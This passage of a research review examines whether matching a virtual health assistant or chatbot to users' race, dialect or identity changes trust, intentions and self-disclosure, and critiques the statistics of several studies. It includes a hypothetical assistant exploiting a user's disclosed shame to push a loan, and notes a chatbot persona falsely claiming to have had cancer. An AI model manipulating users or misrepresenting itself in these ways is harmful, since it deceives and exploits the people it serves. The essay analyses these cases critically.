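A bigger problem is that these coefficients can be large even if nobody cares about sharing a race with the clinician. Each one is the effect of matching on Black participants minus its effect on White participants. Matching gives White participants the White clinician, so if they also prefer the Black clinician, matching has a negative effect on them, and subtracting it makes the coefficient larger. Each coefficient is therefore the sum of the Black clinician's advantage among Black participants and the Black clinician's advantage among White participants.

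This is roughly what happened with intention. The Black clinician's advantage was 0.12 among Black participants and 0.17 among White participants, which add up to 0.29, and neither was significant. If sharing a race with the clinician raised intention, the advantage should have been larger among Black participants, but it was very slightly smaller. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.46 to 0.36, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Attractiveness shows the same pattern more clearly, since both groups found the Black clinician more attractive (0.59 and 0.34). The coefficients for credibility and relevance are also sums of this kind, so on their own they don't show that a shared race raised either rating.

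White viewers in the video trial with human presenters also tended to favour the Black speakers. Cooks and colleagues suggest that White participants may have liked something about the Black figures other than race, such as their voices or apparent ages. Because the trial had only one male and one female figure of each race, it can't separate the effect of a figure's race from the effect of the rest of its design.

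A hospital that wants to reach Black patients may only need to know whether the Black virtual clinician works, not why. Among Black participants, the odds of a stronger intention were about 1.13 times as high with the Black clinician (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.57), which is consistent with a useful benefit, no effect, or some harm.

### Whether credibility explains intention

Cooks and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis to test whether one thing affects another through a third. For example, a Black clinician might seem more credible to a Black patient, which might strengthen the patient's intention to get tested. They estimated the effect of matching on intention, then its effect on each rating, and then added the rating to the first model. If matching affects intention through the rating, the coefficient for matching should shrink in the last step.

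The effect on intention shrank from 0.29 to 0.22 with relevance in the model, to 0.17 with credibility and to 0.07 with attractiveness. All three ratings strongly predicted intention, and Cooks and colleagues conclude that they are important mediators.

The data can't show that seeing the clinician as credible and the information as relevant made people more likely to intend to get tested, because participants gave their ratings and stated their intention in the same questionnaire at the end. Those who had already decided to get tested may have been more willing to rate the clinician as credible and the information as relevant. Some people also agree with most statements. Either would produce a link between ratings and intention even if the ratings had no effect. Randomization doesn't solve this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned the clinician's race but not how credible each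 person found the clinician.

The effect they set out to explain was also uncertain. They judged mediation by how far the coefficient fell, which is a weak test when the starting value may be due to chance. Also asking about intention before the session would have helped. Better still, a trial could vary credibility directly, for instance by showing half the clinicians without a white coat.

### When the clinician only appears in photos

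*A Pilot Study Examining the Efficacy of Delivering Colorectal Cancer Screening Messages* (Krieger, Neil and colleagues, 2021) compared an animated version of ALEX, a static version and a control condition among 1,363 Black and White adults. People who saw the animated version reported stronger intentions to talk to their doctor about screening than the other two groups did (p < .01). Matching by race had a significant effect only with the static version (p = .04).

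That would make sense if a face matters most when people have little other information. Race is one of the few things to notice in a still photo, while a talking figure also speaks, gestures and asks questions. But, as with the faces in the prisoner's dilemma, a significant result in only one condition is weak evidence that the two conditions differ. The result is also not independent of the larger trial, since Cooks and colleagues describe the Krieger article as reporting other findings from the same study. If the pattern is real, improving the interaction would help an assistant more than matching its face to the user's race.

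### Whom people choose, and whether the voice must be human

When people can choose a virtual assistant, most choose one of their own race. In *Voice and Choice*, Maxim, Cooks and colleagues (2025) showed pictures of four virtual assistants to 317 Black adults aged 45 to 74 who were overdue for screening, and asked which one should give them information.

| Assistant chosen | Women (159) | Men (158) |
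| --- | --- | --- |
| Black woman | 84.3% | 31.6% |
| Black man | 7.5% | 53.2% |
| White woman | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| White man | 2.5% | 5.7% |

Race mattered more consistently than gender in participants' choices. About 88% chose a Black assistant, but nearly a third of the men chose the Black woman. A program that automatically gave everyone an assistant of their own race and gender would have given 47% of the men and 16% of the women one they hadn't picked. Half preferred plain text to any talking assistant, and 64% wanted a human doctor to introduce the assistant.

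These are strong preferences, but the study did not test whether people who get their preferred assistant are more likely to be screened. In psychotherapy, people had a similar preference, but matching hardly improved outcomes.

Maxim and colleagues also tested whether a synthetic voice could replace an actor's. A developer can adapt a synthetic voice to each user without paying for more studio recordings. They compared dozens of synthetic voices with the original recordings on pitch, speed and variation in pitch, and used the closest match. In the first experiment, Black adults heard a White male assistant, and in the second, other Black adults heard a Black female one. In both experiments, intentions to get screened did not differ significantly between the human and synthetic voices.

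The researchers also ran equivalence tests with a margin of 0.20 points on the five-point scale, and every test indicated equivalence. But the tests used only the rank order of answers, and the answers were whole numbers. Adding 0.2 to every answer in one group changes the order in the same way as adding 0.9, so any margin between 0 and 1 would have given the same result. The tests therefore show only that the voices are less than a full point apart, not that they are within 0.20. The other effect sizes were small, though, so a good synthetic voice probably loses little.

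The first experiment included a third voice, which Maxim and colleagues made faster and deeper to convey confidence. Listeners rated the same information as slightly more accurate in this voice than in the ordinary synthetic voice (4.19 against 4.05 out of 5), but their intentions did not rise.

### "Dr. Ebony"

A Black persona can also put Black users off. For *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*, Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026) worked with Cierra Sisters, a support organization for Black breast cancer survivors, on a chatbot for scheduling mammograms. A focus group participant had suggested naming it Ebony, and the organization's founder chose its picture. In 2022, the researchers showed each of 494 Black women one of five animated mock-ups. In four of them, Ebony was either a doctor or a breast cancer survivor, and her style was either polite or direct.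 The fifth chatbot had no name or picture and gave only impersonal facts.

Neither trust (p = .29) nor intention to use the chatbot (p = .07) differed significantly across the five versions. The polite doctor scored highest on both, with 3.73 out of 5 for trust compared with about 3.5 for the plain chatbot, and 3.84 compared with 3.50 for intention. Both gaps were just significant (p = .04) in separate comparisons, but with so many comparisons, one or two such results could easily be chance. They are also weak evidence about race, because the plain chatbot lacked a greeting and a personality as well as a Black face, and no participant saw a doctor of another race.

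The written comments are more informative. Many women were pleased to see a Black woman, and one who got the plain chatbot asked for an African American avatar. Others found the persona stereotypical or patronizing. One asked, "Why Dr. Ebony?" and another suggested that Dr. Melissa or Dr. Joan would have worked as well. A third pointed out that not all women of color have natural hair and big hoop earrings. Several suspected that someone was targeting or manipulating them as a group.

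Sixteen of the 367 women who commented on a version with Ebony (about 4%) objected to the name, 11 of them in the doctor groups. Others may have objected without writing it down, because the question only asked what they liked or disliked about how the chatbot was presented. Involving Black women in the design didn't prevent the problem, since a few advisers can't speak for everyone who shares their race. The chatbot also opened with statistics comparing Black and White women, which one participant thought "a bit strong". The women who tested ALEX had praised it for leaving race out of the conversation.

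The survivor persona said that a mammogram had saved its life, and participants objected that a chatbot can't have had cancer. Chatbots with this persona scored no better than the plain chatbot on intention to use (3.48 against 3.50).

### Intentions and completed tests

None of these studies measured whether matching led anyone to complete a screening test. Cooks and colleagues did not follow up with their participants, and the women in the breast cancer study only watched a mock-up.

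A trial with actual patients came closer. The National Cancer Institute says the trial's purpose was to promote "initial and repeat FIT testing". But according to Syfrah (2018), a website that republishes trial registry records, the two listed outcomes are again intentions, to get screened and to talk to a healthcare provider about screening. The trial aimed for 960 patients and ended in January 2024. It compared a virtual human with text, so it was not designed to isolate the effect of race matching. Another trial, with 751 people, varied how much dialect the clinician used, and Syfrah (2021) also lists an intention as its outcome, to talk to a doctor.

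Intentions partly predict screening. Maxim and colleagues cite a study in which 70% of people who strongly intended to get screened did so. But those people had presumably formed their intention for their own reasons. A small increase in intention prompted by an animated clinician, and measured minutes later, may not last until the patient next sees a doctor.

Raisa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Health Assistants in Preventive Cancer Care Communication*, reviewed 17 studies and found that matching by race or gender was a common design strategy. One of the 17, a trial by Champion and colleagues with 1,196 people, tracked screening. Phone calls worked best, while a tailored web program led to no more stool tests than usual care. Oyalowo, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Patient-Directed Messaging on Colorectal Cancer Screening*, counted completed colonoscopies among 600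 people. Generic messages and messages tailored to a person's attitudes and beliefs both led to more completed colonoscopies than usual care, but the trial did not show that the tailored ones worked better. Both trials tested message tailoring, so the effect of a matched face on completed tests remains unknown.

### When matching serves the patient

If race matching works, whether it helps or harms patients depends on the aim and on whether the advice is true. A hospital could use a virtual Black clinician to persuade a Black patient who is overdue for screening to take a stool test. A company could use the same virtual clinician to sell that patient a useless supplement, and the patient might find the clinician equally credible in both cases.

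ALEX does well on both counts, since medical guidelines recommend the screening and ALEX gives reasons and practical instructions that a patient can check with a doctor. One man in the final focus group said, "I wasn't interested until I saw virtual man." He had a test kit at home but had never used it because he didn't know how. The figure seems to have caught his attention, and the demonstration then showed him how to use the kit. He also understood that a bad result would mean a colonoscopy. In his case, a superficial cue led to useful information rather than replacing it.

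Even so, the white coat and stethoscope made ALEX look more expert without adding any medical knowledge. The video of a real doctor partly offsets this, since patients learn from it that the clinician is virtual before the advice begins.

The invented cancer survivor is harder to defend, even though the advice to get a mammogram was sound. Like the chatbot that posed as a graduate, it claimed an experience that nobody had had. One participant proposed keeping the shared identity without the falsehood by having a real breast cancer survivor give her name and say that she is using a chatbot to pass on her message.

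## Matched chatbots and what people tell them about themselves

ALEX and the other virtual clinicians did most of the talking, whereas a counselling chatbot depends on what its users say. Many people find it hard to tell anyone about a gambling habit or a failing marriage. If a chatbot matched to their cultural background made this easier, it might help them more, but its operator would also learn more about them.

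### One script, nine identities

*Racial mirroring effects on human-agent interaction in psychotherapeutic conversations* (Liao, He and He, 2020) describes the central experiment, which tested 212 people. It reports that sharing a race with a chatbot affected how close users felt to it, how satisfied they were and how comfortable they were with self-disclosure. *Design and Evaluation of a Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (Liao, 2021) enlarges the sample to 406 adults living in the United States and describes the method in detail.

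The chatbot held a text conversation based on motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons and plans for change. It asked about the user's biggest challenge in life, how they felt about it, what they wanted instead and what stood in the way. Every user got the same scripted questions.

Only the chatbot's name and profile picture varied. Eight of the nine personas had human faces, with one man and one woman each for White, Black, Asian and Latino users. The other, Robbie, was a robot. The Asian personas were called Jenny and David because no single Asian name would have suited every Asian user. Only their pictures marked them as Asian. None of the personas posed as a real person, and the script included the line "I know I'm not real".

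Liao assigned 170 people to a persona of their own race, 143 to one of another race and 92 to the robot. After the conversation, participants chose a ring in a diagram with "self" at its centre to show how close they felt to the chatbot. They also rated their satisfaction, and they agreed or disagreed with statements about their comfort with self-disclosure, such as "I expressed myself openly".

In Liao's main analysis, racial matching had no significant effect on any outcome across all participants. Liao then analyzed each racial group separately and reported significant effects among the 165 White participants.

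| Average rating, reported for White participants | Same-race persona | Other-race persona | Robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness (1–6) | 3.47 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.48 | 3.30 | 3.52 |
| Willingness to continue (1–100) | 64.9 | 61.5 | 62.9 |
| Comfort with self-disclosure (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.93 | 3.90 |

Participants felt closer to and more satisfied with a persona of their own race than one of another race, but less comfortable opening up to it. The robot matched or nearly matched the same-race persona on most ratings and scored higher on comfort.

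The results for Black, Asian and Latino participants were inconclusive, possibly because these groups were smaller. At the end, participants could choose the personas they would like to talk to, and 60% of all participants and 78% of Black participants chose one of their own race. As with the virtual health assistants, people clearly preferred a match, but it is unclear how matching affects what they say.

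### Problems with the numbers

The statistics reported for the White participants imply an analysis of about 220 people, but there were only 165 White participants. Liao recruited 217 people in a first round in August 2019 and another 189, all Black, Asian or Latino, in October 2020. The first round must therefore have included all 165 White participants and 52 other people. The figures in the table probably describe that whole first round, which is nearly the same sample as in the 2020 article. If so, about a quarter of the people included in those figures were not White.

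The effects also look weaker than reported. For comfort with self-disclosure, Liao gives an F statistic of 40.63, but the averages and standard errors imply about 3.5 (p of about .03). The gap between same-race and other-race personas would then be borderline after a correction for multiple comparisons (p of about .06). A separate analysis of the full sample found no significant difference in comfort between the robot and either kind of human persona.

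Accounts differ even on the direction of the effect. In the discussion chapter, Liao writes that participants were more comfortable disclosing to a persona that shared their identity, such as their race. Pinhanez, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS*, also summarize the earlier work as finding less comfort when racial identities differed. But the published averages show less comfort with a matching persona, and Liao spends a paragraph explaining why comfort fell, so the sentence in the discussion is probably a mistake.

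The gain in closeness has more support. Another analysis of the full sample, with different control variables, found that people felt closer to a persona of their own race and had a stronger sense of working together with it. Matching seems fairly likely to have made this chatbot feel closer. There is no good evidence that it made people more comfortable opening up, and some weak evidence that it made them less comfortable.

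### Feeling comfortable and opening up

Stated comfort is also a poor measure of self-disclosure, because people can feel comfortable while saying very little. One of Liao's participants described caring for a husband on bed rest after prostate surgery while also holding a job. Another wrote only "I have jealousy issues". Either could have agreed with "I expressed myself openly", as 84% of participants did.

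The software saved every message, and Liao counted the words, but the comparison by race uses only the questionnaire answers. A word count would not be enough to measure self-disclosure, because one sentence about feeling stupid for being addicted to cigarettes reveals more than a long complaint about traffic. Researchers would need to rate how intimate each message was, without knowing which persona the user had seen.

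Research on human counsellors doesn't clearly indicate whether people will disclose more to a matched chatbot. Liao cites a 1973 study by Grantham in which 37 Black students preferred Black counsellors and disclosed more to them. *Exploring the Effects of User-Agent and User-Designer Similarity in Virtual Human Design* (2024) cites other research in which ethnic matching did not affect what patients disclosed.

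Whether a chatbot has a visible character may matter more than which group the character belongs to. *From robots to chatbots*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment with a counselling chatbot in which users disclosed less when the interface included a visual cue, especially if the chatbot had an introverted personality. A developer who gives a chatbot a face to match users' race could therefore lose some self-disclosure simply by adding the face.

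### Who people imagine is listening

One reason to expect this is that people seem to talk more freely when they think nobody is listening. In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California had a virtual human conduct interviews like those clinics give new patients. Hatmaker reports in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* that 239 adults took part. The researchers led some to believe that only a computer was involved, and others that a person was too.

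According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, participants who believed they were alone with the computer answered more openly and reported less fear of self-disclosure. They were also more honest about their symptoms, even embarrassing ones, according to USC Today. This evidence is closer to behaviour than Liao's comfort scale because it concerns what people said in the interview.

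In a companion experiment reported in *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues varied whether a person or software ran the virtual human and, independently, which one participants believed was in control. People who believed it was a computer reported less resistance to self-disclosure and less effort to make a good impression. Who actually ran the system affected only ratings of its usability.

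Everyone in these experiments talked to a human-looking figure, so a face need not stop people from opening up if they are convinced that nobody is behind it. A matched face might still remind users of people whose opinion they care about. Liao suggests that sharing a race strengthens the sense of belonging to one group, which increases the pressure to conform and the fear of seeming abnormal. Participants whose chatbot's persona shared their race were also more likely to feel judged. One interviewee, Charlie, liked talking to the chatbot because no family member or friend would hear. A chatbot that looked and talked like one of his cousins might lose some of that advantage.

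This explanation is plausible, but it does not fit Liao's data very well. Fear of gossip should be strongest in small, close-knit communities, but the reported drop in comfort was among White Americans, the country's largest racial group. This objection is somewhat weaker if the figures actually describe the whole first round, though about three quarters of those participants were still White.

People also worry about hurting the listener. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) tested a chatbot that spoke for an out-group in a discussion. Participants said this was easier than talking to members of the out-group would have been, and one explained that an inappropriate remark couldn't hurt a chatbot. People in the comparison condition, which also avoided direct contact, gave similar reasons, so a chatbot isn't the only way to provide this ease. Still, people might tell an *unmatched* assistant things they would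 not tell a human from the group it represents, partly because they worry less about hurting it.

The interviewer's race may also change which answers people give. In surveys with human interviewers, White respondents tend to give more liberal answers about race when the interviewer is Black, and Black respondents tend to express more trust in White people when the interviewer is White. If people treat a virtual interviewer the same way, a matched one should get franker answers to questions about race, even if it gets less frank answers about depression. Liao's script was about personal problems, so it doesn't test this.

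Some evidence suggests that a virtual character's race affects what people say to it. Liao cites a 2012 study by Brahnam and De Angeli in which users' references to race could turn into racist attacks when the avatar was a Black adult. A company could easily misread its users if it treated such conversations as a neutral record of what they think.

### When the match looks wrong, or too close

A persona that is meant to be familiar can also make users suspicious about their data. *Leveraging human-centered design and causal pathway diagramming toward enhanced specification and development* describes focus groups with Black Americans who saw a prototype chatbot called Sesi, which means "sister" in Sotho, a southern African language. Participants questioned its credibility and intentions and raised privacy concerns. Some objected to being treated as if they were African. One said, "We've never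 been to Africa." But participants said they would use the chatbot if it made booking a mammogram quicker than a phone call.

Users may also define their in-group differently from the designers. Chai, an Asian man in Liao's study, talked to Darnell, the Black male persona, and felt an immediate connection because both belonged to a minority. The experiment counted him as unmatched. If unmatched participants felt such connections, the measured effect of matching would be smaller than the effect of *feeling* matched.

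Others want some cultural distance. Charlie thought that a chatbot with his background would be easiest to get along with but might not offer an outside perspective. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 users of AI companions, who wanted both cultural familiarity and perspectives that they associated with other racial groups. They also tested how three language models portrayed companions of different races. All three gave Asian men higher scores for submissiveness than they gave White men, although the instructions stated only the character's race. An Asian user with a matched companion could therefore end up confiding in a chatbot that acts out a racial stereotype.

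### A peer invented for each user

Oh and colleagues built personalized peers and came closer to testing what people reveal, because they scored the depth of every message. But the peers shared a career worry with their users, not an ethnicity, so the results may not carry over to cultural matching.

Users have to share personal details before the software creates the peer. The program that conducts the opening interview may not give advice or emotional support, and is instructed to "gently guide the user to reveal this context". The software then separates known information from missing information and builds the characters using only details the user has given.

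On a seven-point scale, users of the peer chatbot rated its relevance to them at 5.75, compared with 4.19 for the plain chatbot and 4.24 for the one that made generic remarks about its feelings. The scores for sense of a bond were 4.26, 2.89 and 3.25, in the same order. The average depth of users' disclosures did not follow this pattern.

| Average depth of users' messages (0–3) | Invented peer | Generic remarks | Plain chatbot |
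| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening interview | 1.39 | 1.59 | 1.54 |
| Main conversation | 0.78 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| Change | −0.61 | −0.48 | −0.64 |

People assigned to the invented peer revealed least in the main conversation, but they had also revealed least in the opening interview, when everyone talked to the same program. Depth then fell about as much with the peer as with the plain chatbot, so this is not good evidence that the peer put people off. The gap of 0.12 between these two groups in the main conversation is also not significant (p of about .12), even in a rough test that treats every message as independent, which overstates certainty.

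Users did tend to disclose more right after the peer chatbot disclosed something about itself, but it may not have done this often enough to raise the average. Its own messages averaged 0.44 on the same scale, compared with 0.80 for the chatbot that made generic remarks. Oh and colleagues cite experiments by Youngme Moon and by Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues in which people disclosed more to computers or chatbots that disclosed things about themselves. A developer could use that technique without matching the chatbot to the user.

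The effect of a chatbot's self-disclosure may depend on what the user thinks is speaking. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* found that people felt closer to partners whose replies disclosed more (r = .24), and that AI-written replies disclosed more than human ones. But the AI's advantage in closeness held only when people thought its replies came from a human. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) used a scripted counselling session with 193 students and found that the effect of an AI counsellor's self-disclosure depended on whether it looked like a machine or a human. Both findings concern how people felt about the speaker, which can improve without people revealing more, as it did with the invented peers.

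Users in all three groups revealed the most in the opening interview, with a program that had no persona. This is partly because the interview was about their worries, while the later conversation could turn to advice. The result also suggests that a developer who wants personal details can simply have the assistant ask for them.

### How self-disclosure could feed persuasion

Suppose a user tells a matched assistant that she is behind on the rent and ashamed to ask her parents for help. The assistant stores both facts, and a week later it recommends a loan and points out that her parents would never need to know. If the loan seems to help, she trusts the assistant more and tells it more, which makes its next recommendation harder to resist. This is manipulation if the assistant uses her shame to keep her from considering whether the loan is a good idea, even if it says nothing false.

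This loop starts with matching only if a matched assistant gets more personal detail out of her than an ordinary one would, and neither main study supports that. Liao's participants told a scripted chatbot about gambling, debt, illness and infidelity in a session of about 16 minutes, including the questionnaires, and nothing suggests that they needed a persona of their own race to do it.

Matching could still increase how much people disclose in total by keeping them talking for longer. Liao's participants were slightly more willing to continue with a same-race persona than with one of another race. Users of the invented peer rated their wish to keep talking to it at 4.82 out of 7, against about 4.1 for the other two chatbots. Participants gave these answers at the end of a single session, so researchers would have to follow people for weeks or months to learn whether they come back and whether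 they reveal more when they do.

Turning the details into a profile is easy. Oh and colleagues' software did it during the conversation, and its characters were generally better when based on more of the conversation. In interviews that needed six turns, characters based on the first two turns scored an average of 10.1 out of 16 for how well they fitted the user and the problem, while those based on all six scored 13.6. In four-turn interviews, the average rose from 13.5 to 14.3. GPT-4o both wrote and graded the characters, so the scores may be too high. Users were also keener to continue when the chosen character shared more of their skills and interests (r = .48). This correlation is consistent with better profiles keeping people talking, but doesn't prove that they do.

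Separate studies have tested whether arguments tailored to a person's group or opinions are more persuasive. None of the experiments on matched chatbots described here follows the same users through a full cycle, in which they confide in a chatbot, it stores what they said in a profile and uses that profile to tailor an argument, and they then confide more. Software can already handle each step, but whether the cycle reinforces itself remains a hypothesis.

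Users may also protect the wrong information. Liao asked people to rate from 1 to 100 how comfortable they would be sharing various kinds of data with the chatbot. The average was 18 for their phone call history and 32 for their phone number, but 58 for mood tracking and 66 for their sexual orientation. Those who felt a stronger working relationship with the chatbot were less comfortable sharing data overall, so a bond doesn't necessarily make people careless. But Chai said he would withhold his phone number and email address, yet "wouldn't think twice about sharing my childhood trauma". A company could learn much more about how to influence him from the trauma than from his phone number. Privacy laws often give extra protection to details about health or ethnicity, but users may not think of a conversation about their childhood as sharing data.

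## Language models that speak African American English or Queer slang

Even a chatbot with no face or name has to write in some variety of a language, and most assistants default to the standard one. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested how users respond when an assistant uses their own sociolect instead. They recruited 498 Black Americans who speak African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who use Queer slang, and recorded how participants rated the assistant and whether they accepted its suggestions.

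African American English has its own grammar. Speakers can leave out a form of "to be", as in "she fun", and use an unchanging "be" for habits, as in "he be walking to school" (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026, *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*). Queer slang differs from standard English mostly in its words and phrases, many of which came from African American English through drag and ballroom culture. Speakers of African American English usually grow up with it, while people usually pick up Queer slang later in life.

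### Ten questions and half an answer

Each participant watched two videos, both under a minute long, that psychologists use to test attention. One shows people passing basketballs, and the other shows a card trick in which shirts and backgrounds change colour. After each video, they answered ten hard questions, such as how many bounce passes the players made or how many rings the woman was wearing.

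With each question, participants saw the beginning of a suggestion from an agent called Blue or Red, such as "Fa sho, I feel like it's...", which cut off before the answer. They then chose either to use the agent's response or to work out the answer themselves. Reliance was the share of questions on which they chose the agent. Each participant had an agent that used their sociolect for one video and a standard English agent for the other, and the order varied.

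Basoah and colleagues withheld the answers so that people would judge only the agent's way of speaking, but this also meant that nobody could rely on it wisely or unwisely. Although the researchers never calculated any points, they told participants that they would gain points for accepting a correct suggestion, lose points for accepting a wrong one, and get nothing for working alone. Accepting suggestions was therefore the only way to score above zero, which probably helps explain why people accepted about 70% of them.

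The results below cover the 399 speakers of African American English and 406 speakers of Queer slang who recognized the sociolect when they saw it. Social presence is the sense of being connected with the agent. The size of a difference in standard deviations is written as d.

| Outcome | African American English | Queer slang |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliance, standard vs sociolect agent | 72.0% vs 68.4% (p = .03) | 71.2% vs 68.7% (p = .09) |
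| Trust | Higher for standard (d = 0.19) | No significant difference (d = 0.03) |
| Satisfaction | Higher for standard (d = 0.20) | No significant difference (d = 0.07) |
| Frustration | Lower with standard (d = 0.22) | Lower with standard (d = 0.25) |
| Social presence | No significant difference (d = 0.06) | Higher for sociolect (d = 0.23) |
| Preferred the standard agent | 69.9% | 50.5% |

The sociolect agent did better on only one of these outcomes, social presence, and only among Queer slang speakers. Basoah and colleagues had predicted that it would do better on all of them.

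The effect on reliance was small. Out of ten suggestions, speakers of African American English accepted on average about a third of a suggestion more from the standard English agent than from the agent that used African American English. Their stated preference was much stronger, at 70% to 30%, so many people who preferred the standard English agent still accepted the other agent's suggestions almost as often.

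According to the article's abstract, both groups relied more on the agent that used standard English, but the difference among Queer slang speakers was not significant. The two groups' gaps were 3.5 and 2.5 percentage points, and a rough comparison gives a p-value of about .6, so any difference between the groups in how much the sociolect changed their behaviour is too small for this experiment to detect. The groups did clearly differ in which agent they preferred.

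Trust was only weakly correlated with reliance. The correlations ranged from .26 to .39 across both groups and both agents, so trust accounts for at most about 15% of the variation in reliance. Social presence predicted reliance even less well. Queer slang speakers felt more connected to the agent that called them "diva", but they didn't accept more of its suggestions. People who tend to see human qualities in objects and animals also didn't rely on the agents more than others did.

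### What participants said about the agents

Basoah and colleagues argue that speakers of African American English preferred the agent to use standard English mainly because it failed to use their dialect naturally or respectfully. Some written comments support this. One participant said the agent "sounds like a prank". Another disliked an AI talking this way, especially if its programmer "isn't Black". Queer slang speakers also complained of mockery, and one pointed out that even people who use the slang don't use it constantly.

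The researchers' counts of comments suggest that speakers of African American English chose the standard agent more for its clarity and formality than because the sociolect agent offended them. Of their comments, 78 described the standard agent as easier to understand or more articulate, 58 praised its formality and 27 called it reliable. Only 17 called the sociolect agent unnatural, 13 found it unserious and 7 found it disrespectful. People who explain a choice tend to name the strengths of what they chose, so these numbers may understate how many were offended. But offence also doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because Queer slang speakers left 26 comments about disrespect, nearly four times as many as speakers of African American English, and still split evenly between the two agents.

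Queer slang speakers left 156 comments expressing positive feelings about the agent that used their sociolect, compared with 21 from African American English speakers. Basoah and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how people acquire the two sociolects. Someone who grew up speaking African American English with their family may feel that a machine is intruding when it uses the sociolect too. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

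Participants in both groups mentioned how they expect an AI to sound. One speaker of African American English said that the standard agent "sounds normal and like an actual AI", and a Queer slang speaker wrote, "When using AI, I do not need it to sound like a human being." Eight comments described the African American English agent's speech as improper, which fits with many people's low regard for non-standard speech, including their own. Such expectations could change with experience. One participant who felt close to the sociolect agent said this was the first time they had seen an AI use the dialect.

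A more fluent model would not remove the objection about who programmed the agent. De Timmerman and colleagues describe related research by Basoah in which African American users of AI writing tools felt alienated both when the tools failed to recognize their dialect and when the tools imitated it. A developer who fixes the first problem by teaching the model to write the dialect may run into the second.

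### What was wrong with the phrases

The agents' lines differed in more than dialect. GPT-4 translated standard phrases into African American English, and panels of five people then said which variety each phrase sounded like. A phrase passed if at least four of the five chose African American English. The panels came from all demographic groups, so they tested whether outsiders could recognize the dialect, and exaggerated phrases pass that test more easily than natural ones.

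At least one phrase that passed looks like a grammatical mistake. "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be" introduced the answer to a question about the colour of a woman's watch, but this "be" normally marks a habit rather than a fact about a single moment. A fluent speaker might well have thought it sounded wrong without being able to say why.

The translation also changed how certain the agent sounded. "I'm fairly certain it's" became "kinda certain it's", and "I'm somewhat confident it's" became "I'm kinda sure it be". People who can't see the answer have little besides the agent's confidence to help them decide whether to accept it, so a small drop in reliance could come from "kinda" as much as from the dialect. In their comments, nine people called the standard agent confident, but only one described the African American English agent that way.

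The Queer slang phrases have a different problem, which is that some of the greetings also flatter the user. The statements of confidence stayed exactly the same, but GPT-4 produced the greetings by imitating drag performers and other celebrities, including RuPaul, and turned "Hello there" into "Hello superstar" and "Hi there" into "Hi diva". This flattery may partly explain the higher social presence, and an agent can flatter users in any dialect.

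### What the experiment leaves open

The participants read twenty prewritten fragments about two videos instead of having a conversation. The questions were in standard English, so the sociolect agent wasn't responding to anyone who had used the sociolect first. People often adjust their speech to each other as they talk, and an assistant that gradually does the same might come across differently from one that uses a sociolect from the start.

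Agent Blue also had no face, voice or history, so only its dialect marked it as a member of the user's group. In *The Role of Name, Origin, and Voice Accent*, Barfield (2024) gave a small robot an accent, a name and a country of origin, and American participants identified its intended ethnicity with high accuracy. Barfield also describes an experiment by Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt in which the robot's stated origin was enough for German participants to prefer a robot with a German identity to one with a Turkish identity. Speakers of African American English might accept the dialect more readily from an assistant that a Black-owned company had built and introduced, or they might find the combination more contrived.

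The experiment also had no participants from outside the two groups, so it couldn't show whether matching helped in relative terms. White users might have relied on the African American English agent much less than Black users did, even if standard English worked best for everyone. It also lacked an agent that used relaxed standard English ("Sure thing, I guess it's..."), which would have shown whether people were reacting to the dialect or to informality.

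Finally, the analysis leaves out the 20% of African American English speakers and 17% of Queer slang speakers who did not perceive the agent as using their sociolect, so its results apply to people who notice the imitation. A subtler imitation that users barely notice could have a different effect.

### A robot from Berlin

Spoken dialect avoids one of these problems because a person can record it. For *Ick bin een Berlina* (2024), Kühne, Herbold and colleagues had a speaker record the same talk about a Picasso painting in standard German and in the Berlin dialect. Each of the 120 participants, recruited through a university, watched a half-minute video of a small humanoid robot giving one version of the talk.

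Using a real person's dialect brought the robot no visible benefit. Trust averaged 4.59 out of 7 for the dialect robot and 4.72 for the one that spoke standard German (p = .56), and competence ratings were also almost the same. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in trust runs from about half a point in favour of standard German to 0.3 points in favour of the dialect, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

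People who rated themselves as better speakers of the Berlin dialect trusted the dialect robot more (β = .27, p < .05). Kühne and colleagues take this as support for similarity-attraction, but the comparison with the standard robot weakens that reading. The coefficient for the standard robot was .09, which was not significantly different from .27 in a rough test (p of about .3). Once the researchers controlled for age, gender, years in Berlin and device, the coefficients were .35 for the dialect robot and .31 for the standard one, and neither was significant. Good dialect speakers may simply have trusted both robots a little more.

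Other robot studies have mixed results. Kühne and colleagues describe Swiss participants who liked a care robot better when it spoke dialect, and Norwegian hospitals where a robot was more accepted when it spoke Trøndersk, the local dialect. But a hotel robot's use of Franconian, a German regional dialect, made no difference to attitudes. In a British survey, about 4% of respondents wanted a robot to share their accent, while 37% wanted Standard Southern British English. The local status of each dialect could explain some of these differences. In Switzerland, dialect separates insiders from outsiders, whereas many Germans associate the Berlin dialect with the working class. This explanation is a guess, however, because the studies also differ in their robots, voices and tasks.

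### A classroom assistant with three accents

An accent can also change what people think they are talking to. In *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning*, Ravi, Stevens and colleagues (2026) had 33 teachers work in groups of three with a voice assistant called Phoenix. The groups discussed their favourite fruit, ranked items for surviving a shipwreck and then thought up more items. Phoenix had a British, Indian or African American voice, and the language model that wrote its lines received no information about the accent.

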